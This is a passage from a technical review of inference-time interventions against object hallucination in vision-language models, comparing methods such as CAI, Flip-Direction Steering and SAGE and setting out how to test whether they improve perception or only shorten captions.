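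In a sweep on one set of POPE questions, CAI was most accurate with an entropy threshold of $\gamma=0.1$ and a starting point of layer 27. This threshold is low, since a layer that gives one word a probability of 98% and another 2% has an entropy of just under 0.1, and a layer any less certain than that triggers the intervention. Even so, CAI changed only 7% to 39% of tokens on the MME benchmark, depending on the layer.

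The change itself resembles PAI's:

$$s_i\leftarrow s_i+w_i\,|s_i|,\qquad w_i=\text{sigmoid}\big(\cos(x^0,\,v_i)\big)$$

Here $x^0$ is the current token's hidden state at the lowest layer and $v_i$ is the vector for image patch $i$. The weights should favour patches related to the word, but because a cosine lies between −1 and 1, $w_i$ can only range from 0.27 to 0.73. An unrelated patch gets 0.5, which is PAI's usual setting for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The hidden state at the lowest layer also mostly reflects the last word written, which may have little to do with an object the model has yet to name. CAI probably differs from PAI more in when and in which layers it acts than in where it directs attention.

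Timing and depth seem to matter. Without contrastive decoding, CAI lowered CHAIR-s for LLaVA-1.5 from 56.6 to 43.6, while PAI's attention change alone lowered it to 54.8. Adding contrastive decoding brought CAI to 39.6. On POPE, contrastive decoding accounted for most of the gain, with average accuracy rising from 74.8 to 77.1 with the attention change alone and to 83.7 with both. Lei and colleagues do not report object recall for the captions. They also do not test the same late layers with the gate always open, so the separate contribution of the entropy threshold is unknown.

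An uncertainty gate can miss errors that the model makes confidently. In one caption, the model wrote "plane" with low entropy although the image contained no plane, so CAI did not intervene.

CAI also worked on a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, lowering CHAIR-s from 36.2 to 29.8 on the longer captions. Only eight of that model's layers use ordinary attention. The others compress earlier tokens into a running state and have no table of attention weights to edit.

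In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) use the gap between the two most likely words instead of entropy. Their method, Flip-Direction Steering, addresses answers that change when the image changes slightly, for example in exposure, rather than hallucination as such. With 15 such variants of each image, GPT-5.5 changed its answer at least once on 9.6% of questions and Qwen3-VL-8B on 47.6%.

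For each model and kind of image change, they record how hidden states shift when an answer flips. They keep the eight main directions of these shifts as the columns of a matrix $U$. Steering then removes part of the hidden state along those directions:

$$m_t=p_t^{(1)}-p_t^{(2)},\qquad h\leftarrow h-\alpha\,UU^{\top}h\quad\text{while the gate is open}$$

The gate opens when the margin $m_t$ falls below 0.3, closes when it rises above 0.7, and otherwise stays as it was. With successive margins of 0.8, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.5, steering would act on the second and third tokens only. Using two thresholds keeps the gate from repeatedly opening and closing when the margin fluctuates around a single value.

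When two versions of an image lead the model to predict different tokens, the margin is usually low. It was below 0.3 for 93.0% of the tokens where the predictions diverged, compared with 11.7% of the rest. But the predictions diverged at only about one in five low-margin tokens, because tokens where they agreed were far more numerous.

The gate helped in all six comparisons with constant steering. For Qwen3-VL-8B on robot scenes with a smudged lens, the gate raised the share of changed answers that returned to the original from 52.3% to 66.3%. It also raised the share of original answers preserved on clean images from 92.3% to 94.1%. Constant steering therefore disrupted some of the repairs it was meant to make. These scores measure agreement with the model's original answer, which may be wrong.

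### Checking at punctuation

Two unrelated methods are called SAGE. Song and Yoo's Sink-Aware Guided Emphasis adds a bias toward a marked image region in one chosen layer. Shukla and Kira's method, described in *SAGE: Sink-Aware Grounded Decoding* (2026), checks the text at punctuation marks and at conjunctions such as "and" or "but", tokens they treat as attention sinks.

They chose these moments because 88.4% of hallucinations in their data came within five tokens after one. That figure needs a baseline, because if such a token came every eighth token, 71% of all other tokens would also fall within five tokens after one. Nouns, the only words that can name an absent object, also tend to follow soon after a conjunction.

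At each of these tokens, the method compares two maps of the image:

1. It collects the nouns and adjectives written since the last check.
2. It takes the sink token's attention to the image in the middle layers and marks the attended region $R_1$.
3. It uses gradients to find the region $R_2$ that most affects the scores of the collected words.
4. It computes the overlap $o=|R_1\cap R_2|\,/\,|R_1\cup R_2|$.
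5. If $o$ is above 0.5, it sharpens attention on the image. Otherwise, it spreads attention more widely.

If regions of 60 and 50 patches share 40, their overlap is 40/70, or 0.57, so attention becomes sharper. If they share 20, the overlap is 20/90, or 0.22, and attention spreads.

For LLaVA-1.5, checking at these tokens gave a CHAIR-s of 21.3, compared with 39.4 for checking every ten tokens. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the figures were 21.1 and 34.6. These results support the choice of moments, but checking every ten tokens may also mean checking less often and cutting phrases in half. Checking at random positions at the same rate would be a better comparison.

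The main figures are also hard to interpret. They average results from captions limited to 256 and 512 tokens. With the same settings, LLaVA-1.5 had a CHAIR-s of 29.7 at the 512-token limit, so its score at 256 tokens would have to be 12.9 to produce the reported average. But the limit should hardly matter, because LLaVA-1.5 captions are usually around 100 words long.

Shukla and Kira also tried to switch off sharpening or spreading by setting its factor to 0. This sets the values it multiplies to zero, whereas a factor of 1 would leave attention unchanged. The poor results of those tests therefore do not show that the method needs both sharpening and spreading. Anyone reproducing the method will need to check which factor controls which operation, because the algorithm uses $\alpha_1$ for sharpening and $\alpha_2$ for spreading, while the ranges in the appendix imply the reverse.

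### While reading the prompt or while writing

Most of these methods act during decoding. Zhang and colleagues, for example, add their vector to every generated token at the same fixed strength. *Prefill-Time Intervention for Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead proposes changing the stored keys and values once, while the model reads the prompt. It argues that correction during decoding is too late because errors have already begun to accumulate, and reports better results than decoding-time methods on object hallucination benchmarks.

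A change during prefill adds almost no computation per word, and every later token can use it. But it cannot respond to a problem that arises 80 words into a caption, and if it distorts the image tokens, the distortion affects the whole answer. A gate during decoding can respond to each word. It can also act before an error occurs, as in BRACS and CAI, which intervene before the model chooses the word.

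Decoding-time methods have at most one step in which to affect a one-word answer. The model computes the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at the last prompt token, at the end of prefill, so code that intervenes only on generated tokens acts too late to change the answer. BRACS changed POPE scores, so it must also act at that last prompt token, although its published algorithm lists prefill as a separate step before steering starts.

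Triggers that depend on earlier text cannot fire when a model answers immediately. Shukla and Kira acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to short answers because no punctuation comes before the answer. Lei and colleagues suggest an optional threshold based on the average entropy of the words already written, but there is no such average for the first word. Flip-Direction Steering avoids the problem because the models in its tests write out their reasoning before they answer.

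### What strength sweeps reveal

The settings of BRACS show how threshold and strength work together. The last two columns follow from the accuracy and F1 scores that Jana and colleagues report for LLaVA-1.5-7B on adversarial POPE questions:

| Threshold | Strength | F1 | Present objects confirmed (%) | Absent objects wrongly confirmed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0 | 82.1 | 75.2 | 8.1 |
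| −6 | 1 | 81.6 | 74.6 | 8.1 |
| −5 | 0.3 | 82.2 | 75.5 | 8.3 |
| −5 | 1 | 83.0 | 79.9 | 12.6 |
| −5 | 1.5 | 81.7 | 78.6 | 13.8 |
| −4 | 1 | 82.3 | 87.0 | 24.6 |
| −3 | 1 | 81.4 | 88.4 | 28.8 |

A low threshold or a low strength does almost nothing. Raising the threshold opens the gate more often and increases the shortfall wherever the gate was already open. The model then answers "yes" far more often to both kinds of question. This change is hard to see in F1, which stays within two points across the whole table.

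A sweep on yes/no questions also cannot show when steering starts to make the text incoherent. In captions, the range of strengths that have enough effect without breaking the text can be narrow, as it was for PAI, and sometimes the text stays usable only with the gate, as with REVIS. Strength should therefore be swept separately on long answers with the gate in place, since a strength that is safe when the gate applies steering occasionally may be too high when steering is constant.

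A weaker intervention can work better than the strongest one that keeps the text readable. Jung and colleagues found that, on robot scenes with altered exposure, removing half of the flip-related component from Gemma-3-12B's hidden states worked better than removing a tenth or all of it.

### Running costs

The main extra computation is usually a second pass through the model, which some methods need for every word and others need only while a gate is open.

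| Method | Extra work while writing | How often it changes the model | Reported increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRACS | One small matrix calculation per steered layer | 84% of layer decisions on POPE | 25% more time per token |
| Visual-sensitivity steering | A pass without the image for every token | Every token, at varying strength | 105% more time per token |
| CAI, attention only | Logit lens in late layers | 7% to 39% of tokens, by layer | 3% more time per token |
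| CAI with contrastive decoding | Also a pass without the image for every token | As above, plus all word scores | 47% more time per token |
| Sink-Aware Grounded Decoding | Gradients for the collected words | After punctuation and conjunctions | 10.8% more decoding time |
| Flip-Direction Steering | A second pass while the gate is open | 11% to 26% of tokens | 8% more arithmetic (estimate) |

Unmodified LLaVA-1.5 took 31 milliseconds per token in the tests of visual-sensitivity steering and 90 in those of CAI, so only the relative increases are comparable. Visual-sensitivity steering raised the time for a whole caption from 3.3 to 6.8 seconds but hardly changed memory use. Running the two passes in parallel could shorten the delay but would not reduce the computation.

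The estimate for Flip-Direction Steering assumes that the second pass reuses the results of the layers below the intervention. Repeating the whole pass would add about 20% if the gate were open for a fifth of the tokens. Measured times varied much more. For Qwen3-VL-8B on robot scenes with altered exposure, the method took 122 seconds per original image and its variants, compared with 45 seconds for VTI, which needs only one pass per token. On medical images, the two methods took about the same time. Several processes shared each graphics processor in these runs, so the measured times do not show the delay a single user would notice.

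## Testing whether the model sees better or only says less

Suppose a caption mentions eight objects. Each of the first five mentions has a 5% chance of being false, and each of the last three has a 40% chance. If the model stopped after the fifth, its scores would improve sharply:

| | Full caption | First five mentions only |
|---|---|---|
| Expected false mentions | 5 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.40 = 1.45 | 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 |
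| CHAIR-i | 1.45 / 8 = 0.18 | 0.25 / 5 = 0.05 |
| Chance of at least one false mention | 83% | 23% |
| Expected real objects named | 6.55 | 4.75 |

The calculation of the chance that a caption contains a false mention assumes that errors are independent. Over many such captions, this chance equals CHAIR-s. The model sees no better in the shorter version. It makes the same errors in its first five mentions and names 1.8 fewer real objects.

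*Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) confirms that hallucinated objects cluster late in real captions too. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives an example of how this affects scores. Steering with VTI lowered CHAIR-s, the share of captions that contain a hallucinated object, from 53.0 to 36.0 while making captions 18% shorter. It did not improve CHAIR-i, the share of object mentions that are false.

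Dividing by length does not solve the problem. *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports hallucinated objects per 100 tokens:

$$100\cdot\frac{\sum_n h_n}{\sum_n T_n}$$

where $h_n$ is the number of hallucinated mentions in caption $n$ and $T_n$ is its length in tokens. Suppose the five early mentions in the invented caption take up 40 tokens and the three late ones another 40. Stopping early then lowers the rate from 1.8 to 0.6 per 100 tokens. The rate would stay the same only if errors were spread evenly through the text.

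A better comparison is with the unmodified model's captions, cut off after each sentence. The average numbers of real and false objects mentioned up to each cut form a truncation curve, which in the example runs from 4.75 real and 0.25 false objects to 6.55 real and 1.45 false. Anyone can reach the points on this curve by stopping the model early, so a method is worth using only if its captions mention more real objects than the curve shows for the same number of false ones.

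Shorter captions do not always score better, either. *BTS* (Shin, 2026) used contrastive decoding to penalise words that LLaVA-1.5-7B would favour without the image. Captions shrank from 84 to 70 words, but CHAIR-i worsened from 0.257 to 0.282.

### Six methods on the same three models

*Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods on the seven-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP. It measured hallucination with CHAIR and AMBER, and other abilities with MMSTAR.

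Only three of the six methods intervene inside the model's layers. CAAC adjusts attention to image tokens in every decoder layer, CEI adds a vector to the hidden states in layer 10, and AFTER edits the outputs of 64 attention heads. The other three combine word scores from two runs. VCD contrasts scores from the original image with scores from a noisy copy, M3ID contrasts scores with and without the image, and AGLA adds scores from a partly masked copy. AGLA does not edit the language model's attention weights, although the paper groups it with the attention methods. Fazli also led the development of CAAC and CEI.

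The results on 500 MSCOCO images were as follows, with length in tokens:

| Method | LLaVA-NeXT: CHAIR-s | Object recall | Length | LLaVA-1.5: CHAIR-s | Object recall | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0 | 64.7 | 173 | 46.6 | 79.6 | 88 |
| VCD | 42.6 | 69.9 | 171 | 53.8 | 80.0 | 102 |
| M3ID | 40.8 | 65.2 | 190 | 56.2 | 82.2 | 94 |
| AGLA | 29.6 | 59.4 | 173 | 55.2 | 78.2 | 101 |
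| CAAC | 30.0 | 64.8 | 152 | 38.2 | 74.4 | 78 |
| CEI | 30.6 | 64.5 | 140 | 31.0 | 68.6 | 75 |
| AFTER | 25.8 | 62.9 | 216 | 39.6 | 76.5 | 97 |

Hallucination and recall tended to rise and fall together. On LLaVA-NeXT, the correlation between CHAIR-s and recall was 0.73, though this is based on seven points and drops to 0.47 without VCD. The correlation was higher on LLaVA-1.5 (0.90) and InstructBLIP (0.79), so the pattern does not depend on one method or model.

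CAAC and CEI kept recall on LLaVA-NeXT but reduced hallucination only slightly. CHAIR-s improved by 15 and 12 captions out of 500, respectively, and CEI's CHAIR-i worsened from 9.1 to 9.8. On LLaVA-1.5, CEI lowered CHAIR-s by a third, but recall fell by 11 points.

AFTER and AGLA lowered recall on LLaVA-NeXT, even though AGLA's captions were as long as the originals and AFTER's were a quarter longer. A longer caption can evidently include fewer of the objects in an image, so caption length is not a substitute for measuring recall.

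One can estimate how many real objects a method gives up for each false one it removes. If captions mention each real object once, the number of false mentions per 100 labelled objects is roughly

$$F\approx R\,\frac{C}{1-C}$$

where $R$ is object recall in percent and $C$ is CHAIR-i as a fraction. For LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR-i was 0.148 without a method and 0.095 with CEI, which gives 13.8 and 7.2 false mentions. CEI thus removed 6.6 false mentions and 11 real ones, or 1.7 real objects for each false one. The ratio is 1.4 for CAAC and 0.6 for AFTER. Stopping early in the invented caption costs 1.5 real objects for each false one, so CEI and CAAC do about as well as simply cutting that caption off. Only LLaVA-1.5's own truncation curve could show whether they do better than cutting off its real captions.

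Fazli and colleagues call this pattern "risk suppression". Their AMBER results mostly fit it, with a correlation of 0.70 on LLaVA-NeXT between the share of descriptions containing a hallucination and object coverage. CAAC on LLaVA-1.5 is an exception they do not discuss. It lowered that share from 31.3% to 23.0%, while coverage fell only from 48.7% to 48.3%. AFTER raised coverage on the same model to 51.4%, but its developers' procedure uses AMBER data to choose the heads and train a small added network, which may give it an advantage on this benchmark.

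The study used each method's published settings, even on models nobody had tuned them for, so better settings might give better trade-offs. It also compared AGLA, whose code draws words at random by default, with unmodified models that always chose the most probable word. In tests by Jana and colleagues, random sampling alone raised CHAIR-s for LLaVA-1.5-7B by 8.8 points, so AGLA's apparent increase of 8.6 points may have little to do with the method.

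### Little gain in fine-grained perception

A model that uses the image better should also do better on questions that require close looking. MMSTAR has 1,500 four-option questions, 250 in each of six categories. Its developers tried to exclude questions that a model could answer without the image.

On fine-grained perception, only 2 of the 18 combinations of method and model gained more than one point. M3ID raised LLaVA-1.5 from 27.2% to 31.6%, and CEI raised LLaVA-NeXT from 31.6% to 32.8%, a difference of three questions. Fourteen lost accuracy, by up to six points.

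These results give no sign that models perceive better when they hallucinate less, but they are weaker evidence that their perception gets worse. In science and technology, LLaVA-1.5 scored 25.2% without AGLA, and guessing would give 25%, so it had almost no measurable ability to lose. AGLA lowered the score to 14.8%, well below guessing, perhaps because the scoring program could not read some of the answers.

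Overall accuracy is more informative because it uses all 1,500 questions. No method raised it on more than one of the three models. The largest losses were on InstructBLIP, where accuracy fell from 32.0% to 28.3% with CEI and to 28.5% with VCD. If a method changes 20% of the answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, accuracy can easily shift by about one point by chance, so most of the other changes are too small to interpret.

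### A trained adapter and an inference-time controller

Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, are unusually open about how their method changes captions. They began by choosing 32 of the 1,024 attention heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B:

1. They generated captions for 200 MSCOCO images and marked each object mention as real or hallucinated.
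2. They ranked the heads by how much less attention they gave the image around hallucinated words than around real ones.
3. They switched off candidate heads one at a time, including some outside the shortlist, and measured how the log-probability of the hallucinated words changed.
4. They kept the 32 heads with the largest effect, which lie in 19 different layers.

Only one of the method's two parts acts purely at inference time. The other is an adapter trained with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. Sandhu and colleagues restricted the adapter to the chosen heads and trained it to prefer captions written by people over the model's own hallucinated ones. The human captions are shorter, so the training also favours brevity.

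The controller acts while the model writes. It computes the average image attention $g_t$ of the chosen heads and lowers the scores of object words when this average is below a threshold:

$$z_t(v)\leftarrow z_t(v)+10\,\min(0,\;g_t-0.08)\qquad\text{for every object word } v$$

At an image attention of 0.05, the controller subtracts 0.3 from each object word's score, which multiplies the word's odds against a non-object word by 0.74. Even with no image attention, the penalty is only 0.8. The controller takes its list of object words from MSCOCO, which also supplies the objects that CHAIR can recognise. It therefore discourages the same words that CHAIR counts, and the test would not show whether the model invents objects outside that list instead.

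On 400 new images, the two parts had very different effects:

| Version | CHAIR-s (95% interval) | CHAIR-i (95% interval) | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.370 (0.323–0.418) | 0.156 (0.133–0.180) | 61.1 |
| Controller only | 0.310 (0.265–0.358) | 0.141 (0.117–0.165) | 62.1 |
| Adapter only | 0.265 (0.223–0.308) | 0.104 (0.086–0.125) | 27.6 |
| Both | 0.230 (0.190–0.270) | 0.096 (0.076–0.116) | 29.6 |

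The full method lowered CHAIR-s by 14 points, but object recall also fell from 0.78 to 0.70 and captions shrank by half. The controller left caption length unchanged, but its effect was only modestly significant on CHAIR-s (p = 0.03) and not significant on CHAIR-i (p = 0.21). Most of the improvement came from the adapter, so we can learn little from this result about what is possible without training.

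To test whether shorter captions explained the reduction, Sandhu and colleagues gave all versions the same token limits:

| Limit | Unmodified: CHAIR-s | Words | Controller only: CHAIR-s | Words | Both parts: CHAIR-s | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 0.280 | 49.5 | 0.268 | 49.3 | 0.215 | 27.9 |
| 80 tokens | 0.365 | 60.8 | 0.310 | 62.1 | 0.230 | 29.6 |
| 128 tokens | 0.513 | 84.2 | 0.493 | 83.9 | 0.215 | 43.7 |

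They point out that the relative reduction from the full method grows from 23% at 64 tokens to 58% at 128, which they take as evidence against a simple truncation effect. But output lengths still differ under the same limit, because it mainly cuts off the unmodified model, while the full method stops early by itself. Length also has a strong effect of its own. Halving the limit from 128 to 64 tokens lowered the unmodified model's CHAIR-s by 45%, more than the 38% reduction that the full method achieved in the main test.

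The closest match in length is between the full method at 43.7 words (CHAIR-s 0.215) and the unmodified model at 49.5 words (0.280). Between 61 and 50 words, the unmodified model's CHAIR-s falls by about 0.0075 per word. Extending that trend to 43.7 words gives about 0.24, so length could account for most of the difference between 0.513 and 0.215. At 30 words, the trend gives about 0.13, lower than the full method's 0.230.

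This extrapolation is rough, and CHAIR-s alone cannot show whether the model sees better or only says less. A finished 30-word caption can cover the whole scene, while the first 30 words of a longer one may describe only part of it. The full method may therefore name more real objects than a truncated caption of the same length. Sandhu and colleagues themselves call a length-matched comparison with human assessment the most important missing control.

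CHAIR-s fell from 0.230 to 0.215 when the limit rose from 80 to 128 tokens. If the model always outputs the most probable word, a longer limit can only add words to a caption, which should not lower CHAIR-s. The runs may therefore have differed in more than their limits.

The paper's control for head selection is more convincing, though it leaves a similar question open. A second adapter was trained in the same way on randomly chosen heads, with the same number in each layer. On 200 other images, this adapter had a CHAIR-s of 0.400, about the same as the unmodified model, while the adapter on the selected heads reached 0.100, so the choice of heads clearly mattered. But 0.100 is far below the 0.265 that the selected-head adapter scored on the 400 images, a gap too large to be chance. The paper gives no caption lengths for the control, so the selected heads could affect length more than other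 heads do.

Ranking heads by how much their attention to the image differs between hallucinated and correct words may favour heads that track position in the caption. Zohrabi and colleagues showed that attention to the image falls over a caption and that hallucinated words tend to come late. Comparing hallucinated and correct words at the same position would help to separate the effect of position from that of hallucination.

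### Why scores from different papers do not line up

Papers often copy results for competing methods from earlier work, but even the unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B gets very different scores. All the figures below come from captions of MSCOCO images, as percentages:

| Study | Token limit | Way of choosing words | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandhu and colleagues | 64 | Most probable | 28.0 | 10.7 |
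| Sandhu and colleagues | 128 | Most probable | 51.3 | 17.9 |
| Jana and colleagues | 140 | Most probable | 47.8 | 13.0 |
| Jana and colleagues | 140 | Random sampling | 56.6 | 17.8 |
| Jana and colleagues | 140 | Beam search | 50.8 | 15.0 |
| Fazli and colleagues | 512 | Most probable | 46.6 | 14.8 |
| Shin | 512 | Most probable | 51.4 | 25.7 |

The token limit affects the scores most. How the model chooses words also matters, as the three rows from Jana and colleagues show. Shin's CHAIR-s score is typical, but the CHAIR-i score is nearly twice that of Jana and colleagues. Shin rewrote the program that matches words to object types and warns against comparing the absolute values with those in other papers. Prompts also vary, and each group draws its own random set of 400 or 500 images.

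The token limit can change whether a method looks useful. In tests by Sandhu and colleagues, SPIN looked harmful at 64 tokens, where it raised CHAIR-s from 28.0 to 30.3, but helpful at 128 tokens, where it lowered CHAIR-s from 51.3 to 47.5.

Unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B gets very different POPE scores in different papers, even though yes-or-no answers should make results easier to compare. Its accuracy is 72.7% in the tests by Song and Yoo and 86.9% in those by Chan and colleagues. A method could raise the lower score by ten points, a very large gain for this field, and still score below the unmodified model in the other paper. Differences in the image collections, the wording added to the question, the method of choosing output words and the rules for reading an answer can all contribute to such gaps.

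Shin shows how a baseline can produce an apparent improvement. The developers of VCD reported these POPE accuracies for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with random sampling for the unmodified model:

| POPE setting | VCD paper: unmodified | VCD paper: with VCD | Shin: unmodified, most probable word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.3 | 87.7 | 88.2 |
| Popular | 81.9 | 85.4 | 86.3 |
| Adversarial | 79.0 | 80.9 | 83.6 |

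Choosing the more probable answer without VCD did better than the published results with VCD. Shin chose the most probable word both with and without a VCD-like contrast with a noisy image, and the contrast lowered accuracy on the adversarial setting from 83.6% to 80.7%. Shin used a different noise level and a subset of the questions, so this is not an exact replication. The result still shows that a gain over a sampled baseline can come from removing the randomness rather than from using the image better.

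### Telling better sight from a readier "yes"

A model can gain accuracy on yes/no questions just by changing how readily it says "yes", which may explain part of the improvement that Chan and colleagues found. *MHSA* (2026), an attention-correction method for models including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, produced the opposite shift, toward "yes". On MSCOCO questions, it raised F1 by 7.4 points while the yes-rate rose from 40.9% to 50.5%. The unmodified model had said "no" too often, so saying "yes" more often would help even if the model saw no better.

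A measure from signal detection theory helps to separate the two effects. Let $H$ be the share of present objects that the model confirms and $F$ the share of absent objects that it wrongly confirms. Then

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)\approx1$. If a model only becomes readier to say "yes", both terms rise and $d'$ stays about the same. This assumes that the model's internal scores for present and absent objects are roughly normal with equal spread. The following rates for Qwen2.5-VL-7B come from the reported recall and yes-rates on two other image collections:

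| Images | Version | Accuracy (%) | Present objects confirmed (%) | Absent objects wrongly confirmed (%) | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects365 | Unmodified | 83.9 | 73.5 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| Objects365 | MHSA | 91.2 | 90.5 | 7.9 | 2.7 |
| ImageNet | Unmodified | 82.8 | 68.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet | MHSA | 86.7 | 90.2 | 16.8 | 2.3 |

On Objects365, the model became better at telling present from absent objects. On ImageNet, accuracy rose by almost four points although $d'$ fell slightly, as one would expect from a lower threshold for "yes". Accuracy and F1 do not distinguish these cases. Researchers with access to the model can avoid the assumption behind $d'$ by computing the AUROC from the difference between the model's "yes" and "no" scores on each question. The AUROC does not depend on a threshold.

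It also helps to check whether individual answers changed from "no" to "yes" or the reverse. When Shin applied contrastive decoding without the image to LLaVA-NeXT, all 69 changed answers went from "no" to "yes". Accuracy on the random setting rose from 89.9% to 91.1%, but the model also wrongly confirmed more absent objects. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, answers changed in both directions, and the model missed fewer objects and wrongly confirmed fewer absent ones, which is better evidence of a real improvement.

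Raising image attention does not seem to avoid the problem in newer models. *SAVAA* (2026) reports that, on POPE's popular setting averaged over three image collections, PAI raised InternVL3.5-8B's recall from 92.6% to 93.5% but lowered its accuracy from 82.9% to 81.3%. Qwen3-VL-8B's recall rose by about one point, and its accuracy did not change.

Another way around the problem is to ask the same question about two images with opposite answers. In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026) made pairs of images in which two objects swap places. A model that always answers "left" gets exactly half of the left-right questions correct, so a stronger preference for one answer cannot raise accuracy.

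Their steering rule also avoids pushing every answer the same way. For an attention head with output $h$, average output $\mu$ and a direction $v$ that separates opposite answers, it applies

$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha\,\langle h-\mu,\,v\rangle\,v$$

The method moves an output that already leans toward "left" further left and one that leans toward "right" further right, whereas a fixed vector would move both in the same direction. Steering at most 1% of the heads raised average accuracy by 1.4 points in InternVL3.5-4B, 6.5 in Ministral3-3B and 7.9 in Gemma3-4B. This is good evidence that the method strengthens information from the image, although it concerns spatial relations and not hallucinated objects.

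### Random vectors, wrong images and matched timing

Even a real improvement may depend little on the vector or layers that researchers chose. The simplest control is a random change of the same size, but random changes can also affect the result. In a text-only model, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) found that a random direction shifted the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. One random vector is therefore a poor guide to the effects of random vectors in general.

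*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) removed a chosen direction from the hidden states of Chameleon-7B and compared the effect with that of removing equally large components along 20 random directions. Removing the chosen direction had an effect of 15.2 points (95% interval 10.0 to 20.5). The random directions had an average effect of −1.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.6, and none matched the chosen one. With $n$ random directions, the smallest p-value that ranking can give is $1/(n+1)$, so at least 19 are needed to reach 0.05.

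Random directions are still a weak control. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.016, so most random changes barely affect whatever the steering vector changes. A vector from the wrong image is a stronger control, but VISTA's tests don't include one.

*LIFE-VLR* (2026) ran both controls on a three-billion-parameter model that reasons partly in hidden states. Each control's change was matched in size to the change made by steering with the correct image. The paper tested nine strengths on 512 GQA questions, with five random assignments for each control. Steering with the correct image gave higher accuracy than the average of either control at every strength.

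Tests of gated methods need to control for how often the gate fires. The study of entropy-gated rectification compared its changing gate with a fixed one that fired equally often. CHAIR-s fell from 53.0 for the unmodified model to 30.5 with the fixed gate and 29.0 with the changing one, so the fixed gate achieved nearly all of the improvement. The researchers attribute the remaining difference to better timing, but in a test of 500 captions it would amount to only seven or eight captions.

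### A test protocol

The comparison should begin with a new baseline, not one copied from another paper. Both versions of the model should have the same images, prompt, token limit, way of choosing words and scoring program. After fixing the layers, strength and gate on separate images, one can run the following checks:

| Check | How to run it | Evidence that the model uses the image better |
|---|---|---|
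| Equal length | Cut both versions' captions to the same number of words and draw the unmodified model's truncation curve | More real objects for the same number of false ones |
| Object recall | Count real and false objects separately, at full and equal length | False mentions fall while recall holds |
| Yes-rate | Report answers for present and absent objects separately, with the AUROC | AUROC rises, not just accuracy |
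| Random layers | Apply the same kind of change at equal strength to several random sets of equally many layers, leaving out the earliest | The chosen layers beat nearly all the random sets |
| Random vectors | Try at least 19 vectors of equal size, then vectors from wrong images or shuffled labels | The chosen vector beats both kinds of control |
| Confidence intervals | Compare the two versions image by image | The interval for the difference excludes zero |
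| Unrelated ability | Test a task on which the unmodified model is well above guessing, without changing the settings | The interval rules out a loss large enough to matter |

For methods that change individual heads, random heads from the same layers are a better control than random layers. For methods that direct attention to part of the image, a suitable control is a random region of equal size, which Song and Yoo used.

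Comparing the versions image by image matters because they share most of their easy and difficult cases. For yes/no answers, McNemar's test uses only the questions that one version got right and the other got wrong. On the adversarial setting, Shin's contrast without the image corrected 38 wrong answers and made 16 correct answers wrong. If it had no real effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time. Testing three POPE settings gives three chances of a lucky result, and correcting for this raises the figure to 1.2%. On the popular setting, the split was 29 to 14, which is no longer significant after the correction.

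Caption tests need larger samples than most studies use. In Shin's tests on 500 images, between 23% and 30% of captions switched between containing a hallucination and containing none under each form of contrastive decoding. If 26% of captions switch, the $\sqrt{d/n}$ formula used earlier for layer sweeps gives a standard deviation of 2.3 points for the difference in CHAIR-s. A test with 500 captions would then have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of about 6.4 points, but would often miss a 3-point improvement. For POPE, confidence intervals should come from resampling whole images, because the six questions about each image are not independent.

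The unrelated test also needs a large sample, because a real loss can go undetected with only 250 questions. If 20% of the answers change between right and wrong, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy extends about 5.5 points in each direction. Narrowing that to one point in each direction would take roughly 7,700 questions.

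## Checking for damage and comparing with remedies that leave the model unchanged

CHAIR counts only the object names in a caption, so a method can lower the score and still produce poor text. Anyone considering an intervention should check how well the model writes afterwards and whether correcting its captions without changing the model would work just as well.

### Repetition and loops

Zohrabi and colleagues, who showed how word position distorts comparisons of image attention, also measured how an attention intervention affects the model's writing. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 MSCOCO images with and without the intervention, choosing the most probable next word at each step.

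For an image of a pan of food, the unmodified model described rice, broccoli and tomatoes. With the intervention, the caption started the same way but then kept repeating "rice and rice pilaf with" and never mentioned the broccoli. For an image of a street corner, the modified model gave names for two street signs, which the unmodified model had not, but then kept repeating that the signs were on a pole. CHAIR would not count any of the repeated mentions of rice, because rice is not among its 80 object types.

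Their main measure of repetition is

$$\text{RE-}n=\frac{\sum_g\max(0,\,c(g)-1)}{\sum_g c(g)}$$

where $g$ runs over all sequences of $n$ tokens in a caption and $c(g)$ is how often each occurs. The phrase "a cat and a cat" has four pairs of neighbouring words, one of which is a repeat, so its RE-2 is 0.25. For sequences of four tokens, the score rose from 0.02 to 0.93 in the rice caption and from 0.01 to 0.91 in the street caption. The averages over all 500 captions changed much less:

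| Average per caption | Unmodified | With the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 91.5 | 96.2 |
| Number of different tokens | 53.8 | 49.5 |
| RE-2 | 0.094 | 0.154 |
| Longest repeated sequence, in tokens | 3.2 | 7.0 |

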